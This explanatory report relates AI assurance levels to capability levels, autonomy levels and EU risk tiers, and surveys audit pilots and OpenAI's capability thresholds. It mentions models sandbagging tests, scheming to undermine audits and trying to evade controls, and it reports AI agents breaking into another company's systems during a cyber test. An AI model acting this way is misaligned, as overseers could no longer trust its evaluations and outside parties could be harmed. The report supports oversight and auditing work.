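# Relating AI assurance levels to capability levels, autonomy levels and regulatory risk tiers

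## What the four kinds of scale measure

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated claim about a system or organisation is true. For example, the claim might be that a chatbot refuses to help with weapons, or that an AI company guards its models against theft. An assurance level grades that confidence. People deciding how thoroughly to check an AI system usually encounter three other kinds of grade first. A capability level grades what a model or system can do. An autonomy level grades how much it decides and does without a person directing or approving it. A regulatory risk tier groups systems by intended use or possible harm, and determines which legal duties apply. All three affect how much assurance a system needs, but they don't measure assurance itself.

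### One hiring assistant, four grades

Suppose an AI company trains a general-purpose language model, a software vendor builds a hiring assistant on top of it, and an employer installs the assistant. It reads applications, compares them with the job description and gives a recruiter a ranked list of candidates with suggested interview times. The recruiter decides whom to invite and sends the invitations.

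| Scale | Unit of assessment | Who assigns the grade | What the grade triggers | The hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | A model, or a system built on it | The developer or the deploying organisation | Stronger safeguards, or a ceiling on autonomy | C4 of five: can plan and finish a task from a goal |
| Autonomy level | One deployment | The deploying organisation | Supervision and approval steps | A2 of five: advises while people act |
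| Risk tier | A system with its intended purpose | The provider, applying the law | Legal duties before sale | High-risk in the European Union |
| Assurance level | A claim about a system or a company | An independent assessor | How far others can rely on the conclusion | Limited assurance on the vendor's fairness claim |

The unit of assessment is the thing that receives the grade, and it differs from row to row.

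The C and A grades come from a scheme for AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into five capability levels, from C1 (simple perception or reasoning on request) to C5 (running entire operations). An agent's level depends on what it could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. If the hiring assistant could take the goal "fill this vacancy" and work through the steps itself, it belongs at C4, even though the employer only wants a ranking. The deploying organisation assesses capability first, and the result caps the autonomy it may grant. Developers of the most powerful models grade capability for a different purpose. Their policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Skill at ranking job applicants does not affect whether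 a model reaches them.

The employer sets the autonomy level. This assistant only advises, and people carry out every step, so the deployment is at A2. A second employer might let the same product reject applicants and book interviews with nobody approving each decision. That deployment would be at A4, although the capability level would be the same. Zheng and colleagues ask for much stronger justification and safeguards at A4, since people no longer supervise individual steps and some actions may be irreversible.

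The risk tier in the table comes from the European Union's AI Act, which already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. The provider, in this case the vendor, must assess the system's intended purpose before putting it on the market. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a stand-alone system as high-risk if that purpose includes a use on the law's list, subject to some narrow exemptions. The list includes recruitment. The Commission's *Employment* page, a set of worked examples, places candidate-ranking tools in the high-risk tier even where recruiters can override them, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. Adding a human reviewer does not lower the tier, since human oversight is itself a requirement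 for high-risk systems, so the assistant is high-risk at both employers. The vendor may still sell it, but must first show that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy and the control of risks.

The model inside the assistant falls under separate rules in the same law. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, states that the Act regulates AI systems according to risk and general-purpose models according to capability. One product can therefore have two legal classifications, one for the system and one for the model.

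The assurance level applies to a claim. The vendor might claim that its rankings passed a specified fairness test on last year's applications, and an independent assessor might report on that claim with limited assurance. The employer or a rejected applicant can use the level to judge how far to rely on the assessor's conclusion, but the level does not create a legal duty by itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scale for the company that trained the model. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, apply to audits of companies that develop frontier AI, defined as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. The scale doesn't cover the employer, and it covers the vendor only if the vendor significantly extends what the model can do. It still matters to both, because Brundage and colleagues think an audit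 of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying frontier model or system.

A grade applies only to the unit that was assessed. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from a correct finding about one part. For example, an auditor may test the language model alone and correctly find no bias in its answers, but the assistant may still rank candidates unfairly once the vendor adds its own standing instructions and a database of past hires. The error can also run the other way, since strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the complete system low-risk. A vendor might also split the ranking work into modules that each look harmless. Under the European Commission's draft, the law treats those modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences the hiring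 decision.

### Confidence in a conclusion, quality of a system

An assurance level describes how confident an assessor can be in a conclusion about a system, even if that conclusion is negative. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. In the hiring case, an assessor with months of access to the logs, free to rerun rankings with altered CVs, might establish beyond serious doubt that the assistant pushes disabled candidates down the list. An assessor who spent a week reading the vendor's documents and noticed nothing wrong would have very little assurance, even if the system were excellent.

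Published reports probably encourage the confusion. Brundage and colleagues mostly give examples of favourable findings, because in practice the auditor and the company work together and the company can fix problems before the results are published. A reader who sees high assurance levels mainly alongside favourable findings will start to treat the level as a judgement of the company.

Accountants who check environmental reports encounter the same misunderstanding. In *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), Gill Spaul of the accounting network Crowe Global explains that a favourable opinion means the company has reported appropriately, not that it is "incredibly green". A company could report that it is failing to collect the data it needs, and the practitioner could accept that report as accurate. The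 wording of the claim therefore matters as much as the level of assurance. An assessor can confirm with great confidence that a vendor tests its rankings for bias every quarter, even if the rankings remain biased.

Required rigour grades how strictly engineers must develop and check a system. Engineering standards set it before the work begins, whereas an assurance level describes how well the evidence supports a claim once somebody has examined it. If a standard required the strictest testing for the hiring assistant, the vendor might still skip half of it, so the requirement alone would give nobody grounds for confidence. Strict development does produce test records and reviews that an assessor can use, but the assessor may use them to conclude, with high assurance, that the vendor fell short of the required rigour.

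### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants grade confidence at two levels, and writers on AI have borrowed their terms. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements, defines both levels in terms of "engagement risk". This is the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion about information that contains a material misstatement, roughly an error large enough to matter to the people relying on it.

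For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level, though never to zero, and then gives a positive opinion. For the hiring assistant, the opinion would read, "In our opinion, the vendor's statement about its fairness test is reasonably stated." For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, does less work and words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing came to their attention to indicate a material misstatement. The threshold for what counts as material stays the same. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains that the evidence differs, with fewer or different tests, or smaller samples, at the limited level.

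A practitioner who finds something wrong has to qualify the conclusion in both limited and reasonable assurance engagements. If the practitioner cannot obtain the intended level of assurance, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the standard requires them to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw from the engagement.

The standard also separates engagements by who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, the vendor would run the fairness test and the practitioner would examine the result, while in a direct engagement the practitioner would run the test. The type of engagement is independent of the assurance level, so a report on the hiring assistant needs to state both.

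ICAEW names only two restrictions on limited assurance: it must be lower than reasonable assurance, and it must be meaningful, which under the standard means likely to raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Two limited assurance reports can therefore provide very different levels of assurance. ICAEW contrasts the half-year review of a listed company's accounts with a check on a carbon footprint that one employee worked out in a spreadsheet. The company's auditor already knows its controls from the annual audit, so questions to management and a look at the trends can provide much of the evidence needed. The same procedures may yield much less for the carbon footprint. A vendor's fairness claim probably resembles the carbon footprint, because its criteria are new and there is no long record to compare it against. Anyone relying on such a report needs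 the description of the work performed to judge how much weight to give the label.

### Order without distance

Limited and reasonable assurance form an ordinal scale, whose grades have an order but no fixed distances between them. The other scales are also ordinal. C4 is above C3, but there is no basis for assuming that the step from C3 to C4 equals the step from C2 to C3, or that C4 is twice C2. Adding or averaging such numbers needs separate justification.

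A 3 on one scale has no built-in relation to a 3 on another. C3 describes an agent that can plan, call software tools and complete tasks that people define. A3 is permission to act under supervision, and AAL-3 is an audit lasting years with full access to the company. A company could undergo an AAL-3 audit while its customers limit its C5 system to A1. Level 3 can also differ between two autonomy scales. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier scale, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in which the agent at level 3 plans and executes most of the work and the user acts as a consultant, whereas at A3 a person still supervises.

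Zheng and colleagues pair the numbers within their own scheme, so that a C3 agent may receive at most A3. This is a mapping, a stated rule that takes positions on one or more scales and returns a position on another. They chose both the rule and the number of levels. Five levels suited ExxonMobil's internal reviews, and they accept that other organisations may want more or fewer. If there were four levels of permission and five of capability, the levels could no longer be matched by number, and someone would have to justify each pairing.

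### Names that collide

The abbreviation AAL has at least three meanings in this area. Brundage and colleagues use it for the AI Assurance Level of an audit. Six months later, Zheng and colleagues used it for the Allowed Autonomy Level of a deployment, which runs from A1 to A5. NIST, the US standards agency, uses it for Authenticator Assurance Levels, which concern how reliably a login process confirms who is signing in. A memo placing the hiring assistant "at AAL-2" could refer to a moderately deep audit of the model's developer, to an assistant that may only advise, or to the recruiter's login. It is safest to use AAL only for AI Assurance Levels and to write A1 to A5 for allowed autonomy.

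The meaning of "assurance" also varies. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), from the US research organisation MITRE, uses it for a process of discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life. A team can carry out this process diligently without saying how confident it is in any particular claim. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word for a process, but distinguishes it from auditing. It describes audits as looking mainly at outcomes after deployment and searching for failures to comply, while assurance also covers how people built the system and aims to improve it along the way. Brundage and colleagues include company processes and continuing oversight in what they call an audit, so much of the same work goes by both names. A buyer comparing two offers should ask which claims each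 assessor will examine and how confident the assessor will be in the conclusion.

### The order of the task

The choice of how deeply to check an AI system starts with classifying the capability of the model or system, the autonomy of the deployment and the risk tier of the intended use. It helps to write down the unit beside each grade. Combining the three grades under a stated mapping then gives an assurance requirement. It makes sense to choose the assurance level and name the claims it must cover only after that step. The classification has to be redone when something relevant changes. If the vendor replaces the model, the capability level may change, and if the employer lets the assistant reject applicants by itself, the autonomy level certainly does. Either change may also undermine an audit finding that was correct when the auditor signed it.

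## The four AI Assurance Levels and what each lets an auditor conclude

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as an assessment by outsiders who can see non-public information. These auditors check a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its systems and practices against relevant standards. In January 2026 they proposed four levels of confidence that such an audit can support: limited (AAL-1), moderate (AAL-2), high (AAL-3) and very high assurance (AAL-4). At each higher level, the auditor spends more time and money, sees more of the company and takes less on trust. Their glossary places the accountants' "reasonable assurance" at AAL-2, so the top two levels go beyond the accountants' scale. For AAL-4 they borrowed from arms control treaty verification.

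The table gives their estimates as of January 2026. They describe the costs as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access to models | Cost | When auditors might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Gray-box | About $1 million or more | Early to mid 2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
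| AAL-4 | Continuous | White-box, plus checks on hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The AAL-2 date depended on better ways to protect trade secrets and on more standardized methods. The two 2027 dates depended on significant investment beginning soon.

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, much as a customer would, without seeing how the model produced them. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. The boundaries between these categories are imprecise. The glossary counts a model's written-out reasoning (its "chain of thought") and its raw scores for possible next words ("logits") as gray-box information, but auditors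 at AAL-1 receive both as part of black-box access, so anyone commissioning an audit should write down exactly what the auditors will see.

### AAL-1: a short look at one system

At AAL-1, a single organisation or small team examines one system. The auditors can query several versions of the model and switch off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. They run their own private tests for dangerous skills, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and do some red-teaming, which means attacking the system to find out how it fails. For information about the company, they rely mainly on written statements, an organisation chart and a few interviews about who reports to whom.

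This is enough to find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, basic failures in the safeguards, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. An auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. As in an accountant's limited assurance opinion, the auditor reports only that they found no evidence of a problem.

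The team would miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, and it would not notice if staff ignored the documents it had read. It could not detect a system that the company had not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call this an audit, but they include it because it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

### AAL-2: evidence from inside the company

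At AAL-2, auditors still use the company's documents to save time, but they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves over several months. The company gives them its unredacted safety case (a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe) and its records of governance decisions, past incidents and computing power use.

The auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests to check whether staff ran them as described. They remove the safeguards to see what the model does without them, and they look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They take a statistical signature of the model to confirm that customers are getting the same model. They also interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams about how decisions are made in practice.

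AAL-2 auditors could report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular deployment. They can uncover sloppiness, cherry-picked test results and, in the areas examined, differences between policy and practice. The audit assumes that the sampled areas are typical of the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors. They would probably miss a secret training run or a long-running cover-up.

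Independence rules are also stricter than at AAL-1. Auditors must be accredited, people who move between the company and the audit firm must observe a cooling-off period, and the firm must not depend too heavily on one client's fees.

### AAL-3 and AAL-4: allowing for deception

According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors at the two lower levels may catch honest mistakes and some selective reporting, but they are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. At AAL-3, auditors plan for deception. Everything the company does is in scope by default. The lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialist teams, and can examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant. Automated tools continuously monitor the models' behaviour. Auditors also track how the company uses its computing power, which makes a large training run hard to hide.

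Someone other than the audited company must fund an AAL-3 audit. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. The auditors might conclude that they can see all major training runs and deployments, and that the accounts show no undisclosed run above an agreed size. They still assume that the monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. When the stakes are very high, someone convinced that the company would take any chance to cheat would not rely on AAL-3.

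AAL-4 is meant to satisfy sceptics by letting auditors determine whether a company is obeying agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even if it has tried to evade them. Several independently selected teams inspect data centres at short notice, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting unaccounted-for computing power. Hardware produces cryptographically signed records of its configuration, and inspectors take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Entirely new evasion techniques or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography could still defeat these checks. Brundage and colleagues see AAL-4 being used for tasks such as checking an agreement between the United States and China on safety standards, and they expect that governments would have to take part.

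Deception by a model is a separate problem from deception by a company, and AAL-2 auditors already look for model deception when they test for sandbagging. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. After that, auditors would need methods that can withstand deception by both people and AI systems.

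### How an accurate finding can mislead

Abstraction errors can arise in at least four ways.

Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and treats it as typical. A developer usually has many other systems, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The developer of the hiring assistant's model might pass an audit of its public chatbot while supplying the assistant's vendor with a version that has fewer guardrails.

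Configuration drift can mislead an auditor even if the model stays the same. The company might relax a filter, connect a new tool or change which model answers which users. The auditor's finding remains true of the configuration tested, but it may no longer hold for the product.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with it when agent software links many steps together or when a user splits the task across several conversations, and tests of single conversations would not reveal this.

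Finally, a company may protect its public interface well but leave its research servers exposed. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the public product's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

They do not match each error to a level. The table below infers the match from what auditors see and do at each one.

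| Error | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | Still possible | Less likely, but only for sampled systems | Unlikely, apart from small hidden projects | Very unlikely |
| Configuration drift | Still possible | Less likely, since auditors compare the tested and deployed models | Unlikely while monitoring works | Very unlikely |
| Unsafe assembly | Less likely within the one system | Less likely across the safeguards examined | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
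| Mismatched security boundary | Still possible | Auditors can find basic failures | Unlikely, if the hardware is sound | Very unlikely |

The errors are hard to avoid because auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to relate its findings to the whole company, even if it examines only one part. They ask lead auditors to study computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware records may reveal a model that nobody mentioned, and knowing who wrote a document and under what pressure helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

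### Audits and pilots in 2026

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, in the full sense they meant, did not yet exist. They did count one review among the first AAL-1 audits, in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

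The proposal appeared alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. Fortune (2026) likened AAL-1 to the external evaluations that AI companies already used. The comparison fits only the better evaluations, since AAL-1 auditors also receive non-public information and can turn off the safety filters. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions plans for audit pilots but says the institute does not aim to become the auditor itself.

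METR came closer to AAL-2 later in the year, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing staffing records, computing use and performance data for released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Even with months of privileged access, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

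The same access let METR check one of Anthropic's conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

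This work resembles AAL-2 in its length, documents and interviews. But its subject was much narrower than the company-wide practices an AAL-2 audit should cover, and Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. METR had carried out an earlier exercise in February and March, which it lists in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 therefore looks about right for some of AAL-2's methods but optimistic for the level as a whole.

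According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outside readers therefore saw far less than METR did, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

The AAL scale is ambiguous about whose confidence it measures. In the main text of their proposal, Brundage and colleagues define a level by how confident the auditor is, but in the glossary they define it by how confident a sceptical outsider can be. The two differ when evidence is heavily redacted, because the outsider has to trust the auditor's reading of evidence that nobody else can check. People who see only a public summary should treat the stated level as an upper limit on their own confidence.

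### Assessors inside the companies

AAL-3 and AAL-4 need continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues suggested that auditors could work inside a company with about as much access as its employees have, as inspectors already do at large banks and nuclear plants in the United States. Two AI companies tried versions of this in late 2026.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and the use of internal tools in October, but kept the right to redact some sensitive findings. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside organisations that would work with the company.

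The terms for assessors at OpenAI fall well short of AAL-3, under which auditors could interview anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six people at OpenAI into whether models try to undermine the controls on them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a critic's complaint that none of the assessors can see the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

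These limits may affect the result. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in early December that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

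In a six-week pilot that began in December, the nonprofit research lab Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which fits the AAL-3 rule on funding, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The assessors can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, while the public will learn only about released models. Readers who generalise from those models would make the portfolio error even if the assessors avoid it.

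Transluce assigns no AAL to the pilot. The pilot's length and narrow scope suggest AAL-1, though its access to non-public tests and raw reasoning goes somewhat beyond that level. Goodfire's work is harder to place on the scale because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Assessors working inside a company may see more, but the level depends on what they are allowed to examine, whom they can question and whether they can follow unexpected leads. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the general point in its title.

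AAL-4 still depends on technology that is not ready for the largest models. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a company's weights or infrastructure. One candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. By then, researchers had also run confidential tests inside secure hardware with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside commercial use. Reaching AAL-4 by late 2027, as estimated, would require rapid progress from there.

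### A floor, a goal and a gap

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The most advanced developers could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

Beyond this, they decline to say which capability or risk calls for which level. Their general guidance is that lower levels may suit cases where a mistaken audit would do less harm, and higher levels may suit more serious risks or companies with strong reasons to cut corners. They expect some future systems to merit the highest levels.

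Brundage and colleagues give several reasons for stopping there. Different people need audits for different purposes. A customer may want to reduce uncertainty before buying, while rival governments may need proof that neither is cheating. A single standard would be too weak for the governments or too burdensome for the customer. Demanding more audits than qualified people can perform would also encourage bad ones. Finally, the levels are still preliminary. Brundage and colleagues want pilots to test them and an oversight body to define them more precisely. That body would be modelled on the one that supervises auditors of listed companies in the United States.

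### Deciding who needs an audit

Brundage and colleagues discuss which developers should need an audit in Appendix H of their proposal. They chose their one-year cut-off for frontier AI because it tracks what systems can do. Laws more often use computing power, revenue or spending, which are easier to administer and more predictable for companies but are only proxies for capability.

A proxy can also go out of date. Early rules counted the computing power used in pre-training, the initial stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of data. Developers have since gained more from later training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, so two models with the same pre-training can now differ greatly in ability.

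The one-year rule also has weaknesses, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge some of them in the appendix. The rule covers general ability, so it would miss a specialised biology model that is dangerous but scores poorly on broad tests. They suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could bring such models into scope. They also warn that a slowdown in progress would leave very few systems within the limit, though this is not certain, because other developers would also have time to catch up with the leaders.

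A more serious problem is that the cut-off for frontier AI moves as models improve. After enough progress, a model that can help with cyberattacks would no longer count as frontier AI, even though it would still have that ability. The one-year rule is useful for directing scarce auditors to the newest and least understood systems, but it should not be used to decide whether an older system is safe enough to leave unaudited.

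Any threshold will subject some low-risk companies to unnecessary audits and miss some dangerous ones. Small companies might abandon products because they cannot afford even AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues suggest that expert regulators could grant quick exemptions, and that whoever sets a threshold should be able to change it. The burden also depends on the standards the company has to meet. These are separate from the assurance level, so an auditor could check a very lax standard at AAL-3.

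### Testing the reasons

The argument from different purposes is convincing. Suppose the developer of the hiring assistant's model promises not to train a certain kind of dangerous model. An AAL-2 audit might satisfy the software vendor, which mainly wants a dependable supplier. A rival government relying on the same promise would have to allow for deliberate cheating, so it might need AAL-4. The developer's capability level is the same in both cases, so a rule based on capability alone would set the wrong assurance level for at least one of them.

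The shortage of auditors is a weaker reason, because it may justify phasing in a requirement but does not change how much confidence a risk calls for. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible, so practicality probably influenced their choice of AAL-2 as a goal. A company board should not read the recommendation as saying that AAL-2 is sufficient for its most dangerous models. It should be similarly cautious about AAL-1, the floor, because a developer can meet it with a few weeks' work on one system, which reveals little about the rest of the company.

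Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If so, any mapping would need to be revised often, but a provisional one could still help people who have to commission audits now.

Brundage and colleagues give no figures for how often an AAL-1 audit misses a problem that an AAL-2 audit would find. Without such figures, nobody can calculate what the extra money spent on an AAL-2 audit buys. They propose measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which would be a start.

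The descriptions of the levels already support a partial mapping from claims to levels. AAL-1 may be enough for a claim that a system showed no dangerous ability under standard tests. AAL-2 can support a claim that the company followed its own release procedure. A claim that there was no secret training run above a certain size needs AAL-3, or AAL-4 if it has to hold against a company determined to cheat. Someone who needs to know about secret training runs can therefore rule out AAL-1 and AAL-2 without knowing the model's capability level.

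Capability still matters for deciding which claims to check, because a secret training run is more worrying if the resulting model could be dangerous. But developers usually grade their own models' capabilities, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold show that an informed outsider can disagree with the grade. If the required AAL depended on the developer's grade alone, a company could get a shallower audit by underrating its model.

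## Finding the capability level of a model

Capability affects which claims are worth checking and how much harm a mistaken conclusion could do. Capability scales fall into two families. General scales grade how well a model performs across many kinds of task. Dangerous-capability thresholds each cover one ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as hacking or designing a pathogen.

### General ability

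The best-known general scale comes from *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Morris and colleagues graded performance separately from breadth. Above Level 0, which means no AI, their performance levels run as follows:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better
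- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at or above the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Each of these grades can apply to a narrow task or to general ability. In 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT as Emerging for general ability and AlphaFold as Superhuman for the narrow task of predicting the shapes of proteins.

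To earn a general grade, a system must perform at that level on most tasks, so its best skills may be far above its overall grade. The scale is now mainly of historical interest. It came without an agreed set of tests, and a grade does not automatically trigger any safeguard. A vendor choosing a model for the hiring assistant might learn from its grade that the model reasons well, but not whether it ranks disabled candidates fairly or could help someone break into the employer's network.

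### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could contribute to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with "no ready precedent".

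| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with suitable equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without people, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
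| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI first runs evaluations to detect these abilities. If a model reaches High, the company must have strong enough safeguards before deployment and protect the model against theft during development. In cybersecurity, a model at High also requires safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The 2025 text committed OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be.

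This version dropped two lower grades, Low and Medium. It also split an older category called Model Autonomy. Self-improvement kept its thresholds, while the abilities to act alone for long periods and to self-replicate became research topics without thresholds, as did nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning.

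In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements, but said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August it announced that it would revise the framework, and two weeks later it applied the existing cyber definitions to a new model.

The same people judge a model at either threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject" the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI can bring in outside testers where it thinks a deployment warrants them, but crossing a threshold does not transfer the judgement to anyone else. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the company's promises about safeguards are a weak commitment because they include little about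 the level of assurance. The objection is fair, because "sufficiently minimize" describes how good the safeguards must be but does not specify how confident anyone must be that they work.

### From evaluation to safeguard: Astra

OpenAI first put the Critical threshold to use with its model GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that the model might have Critical cyber abilities and began monitoring every use of it with software tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the other controls, including stronger barriers between test environments and the internet. Staff were expected to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

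OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, citing the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a cyber test. It then continued with smaller training runs under tighter controls, and restarted a large run on 28 August.

By 1 September OpenAI had changed its assessment from "may" to "meets". Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 newer serious flaws, made public between June and August. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control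 of a hardened operating system.

The same post published the formal Critical finding and declared that Astra's safeguards met the standard for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. Crossing the threshold had clearly changed the safeguards, delayed the model and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. However, OpenAI itself decided both that the model had crossed the threshold and that the response was adequate.

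Outside evidence comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, while Sol's was 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, which suggests that the labels may not rank the challenges by how hard they are for a model, so a capability threshold defined as "solves Hard challenges" would need care.

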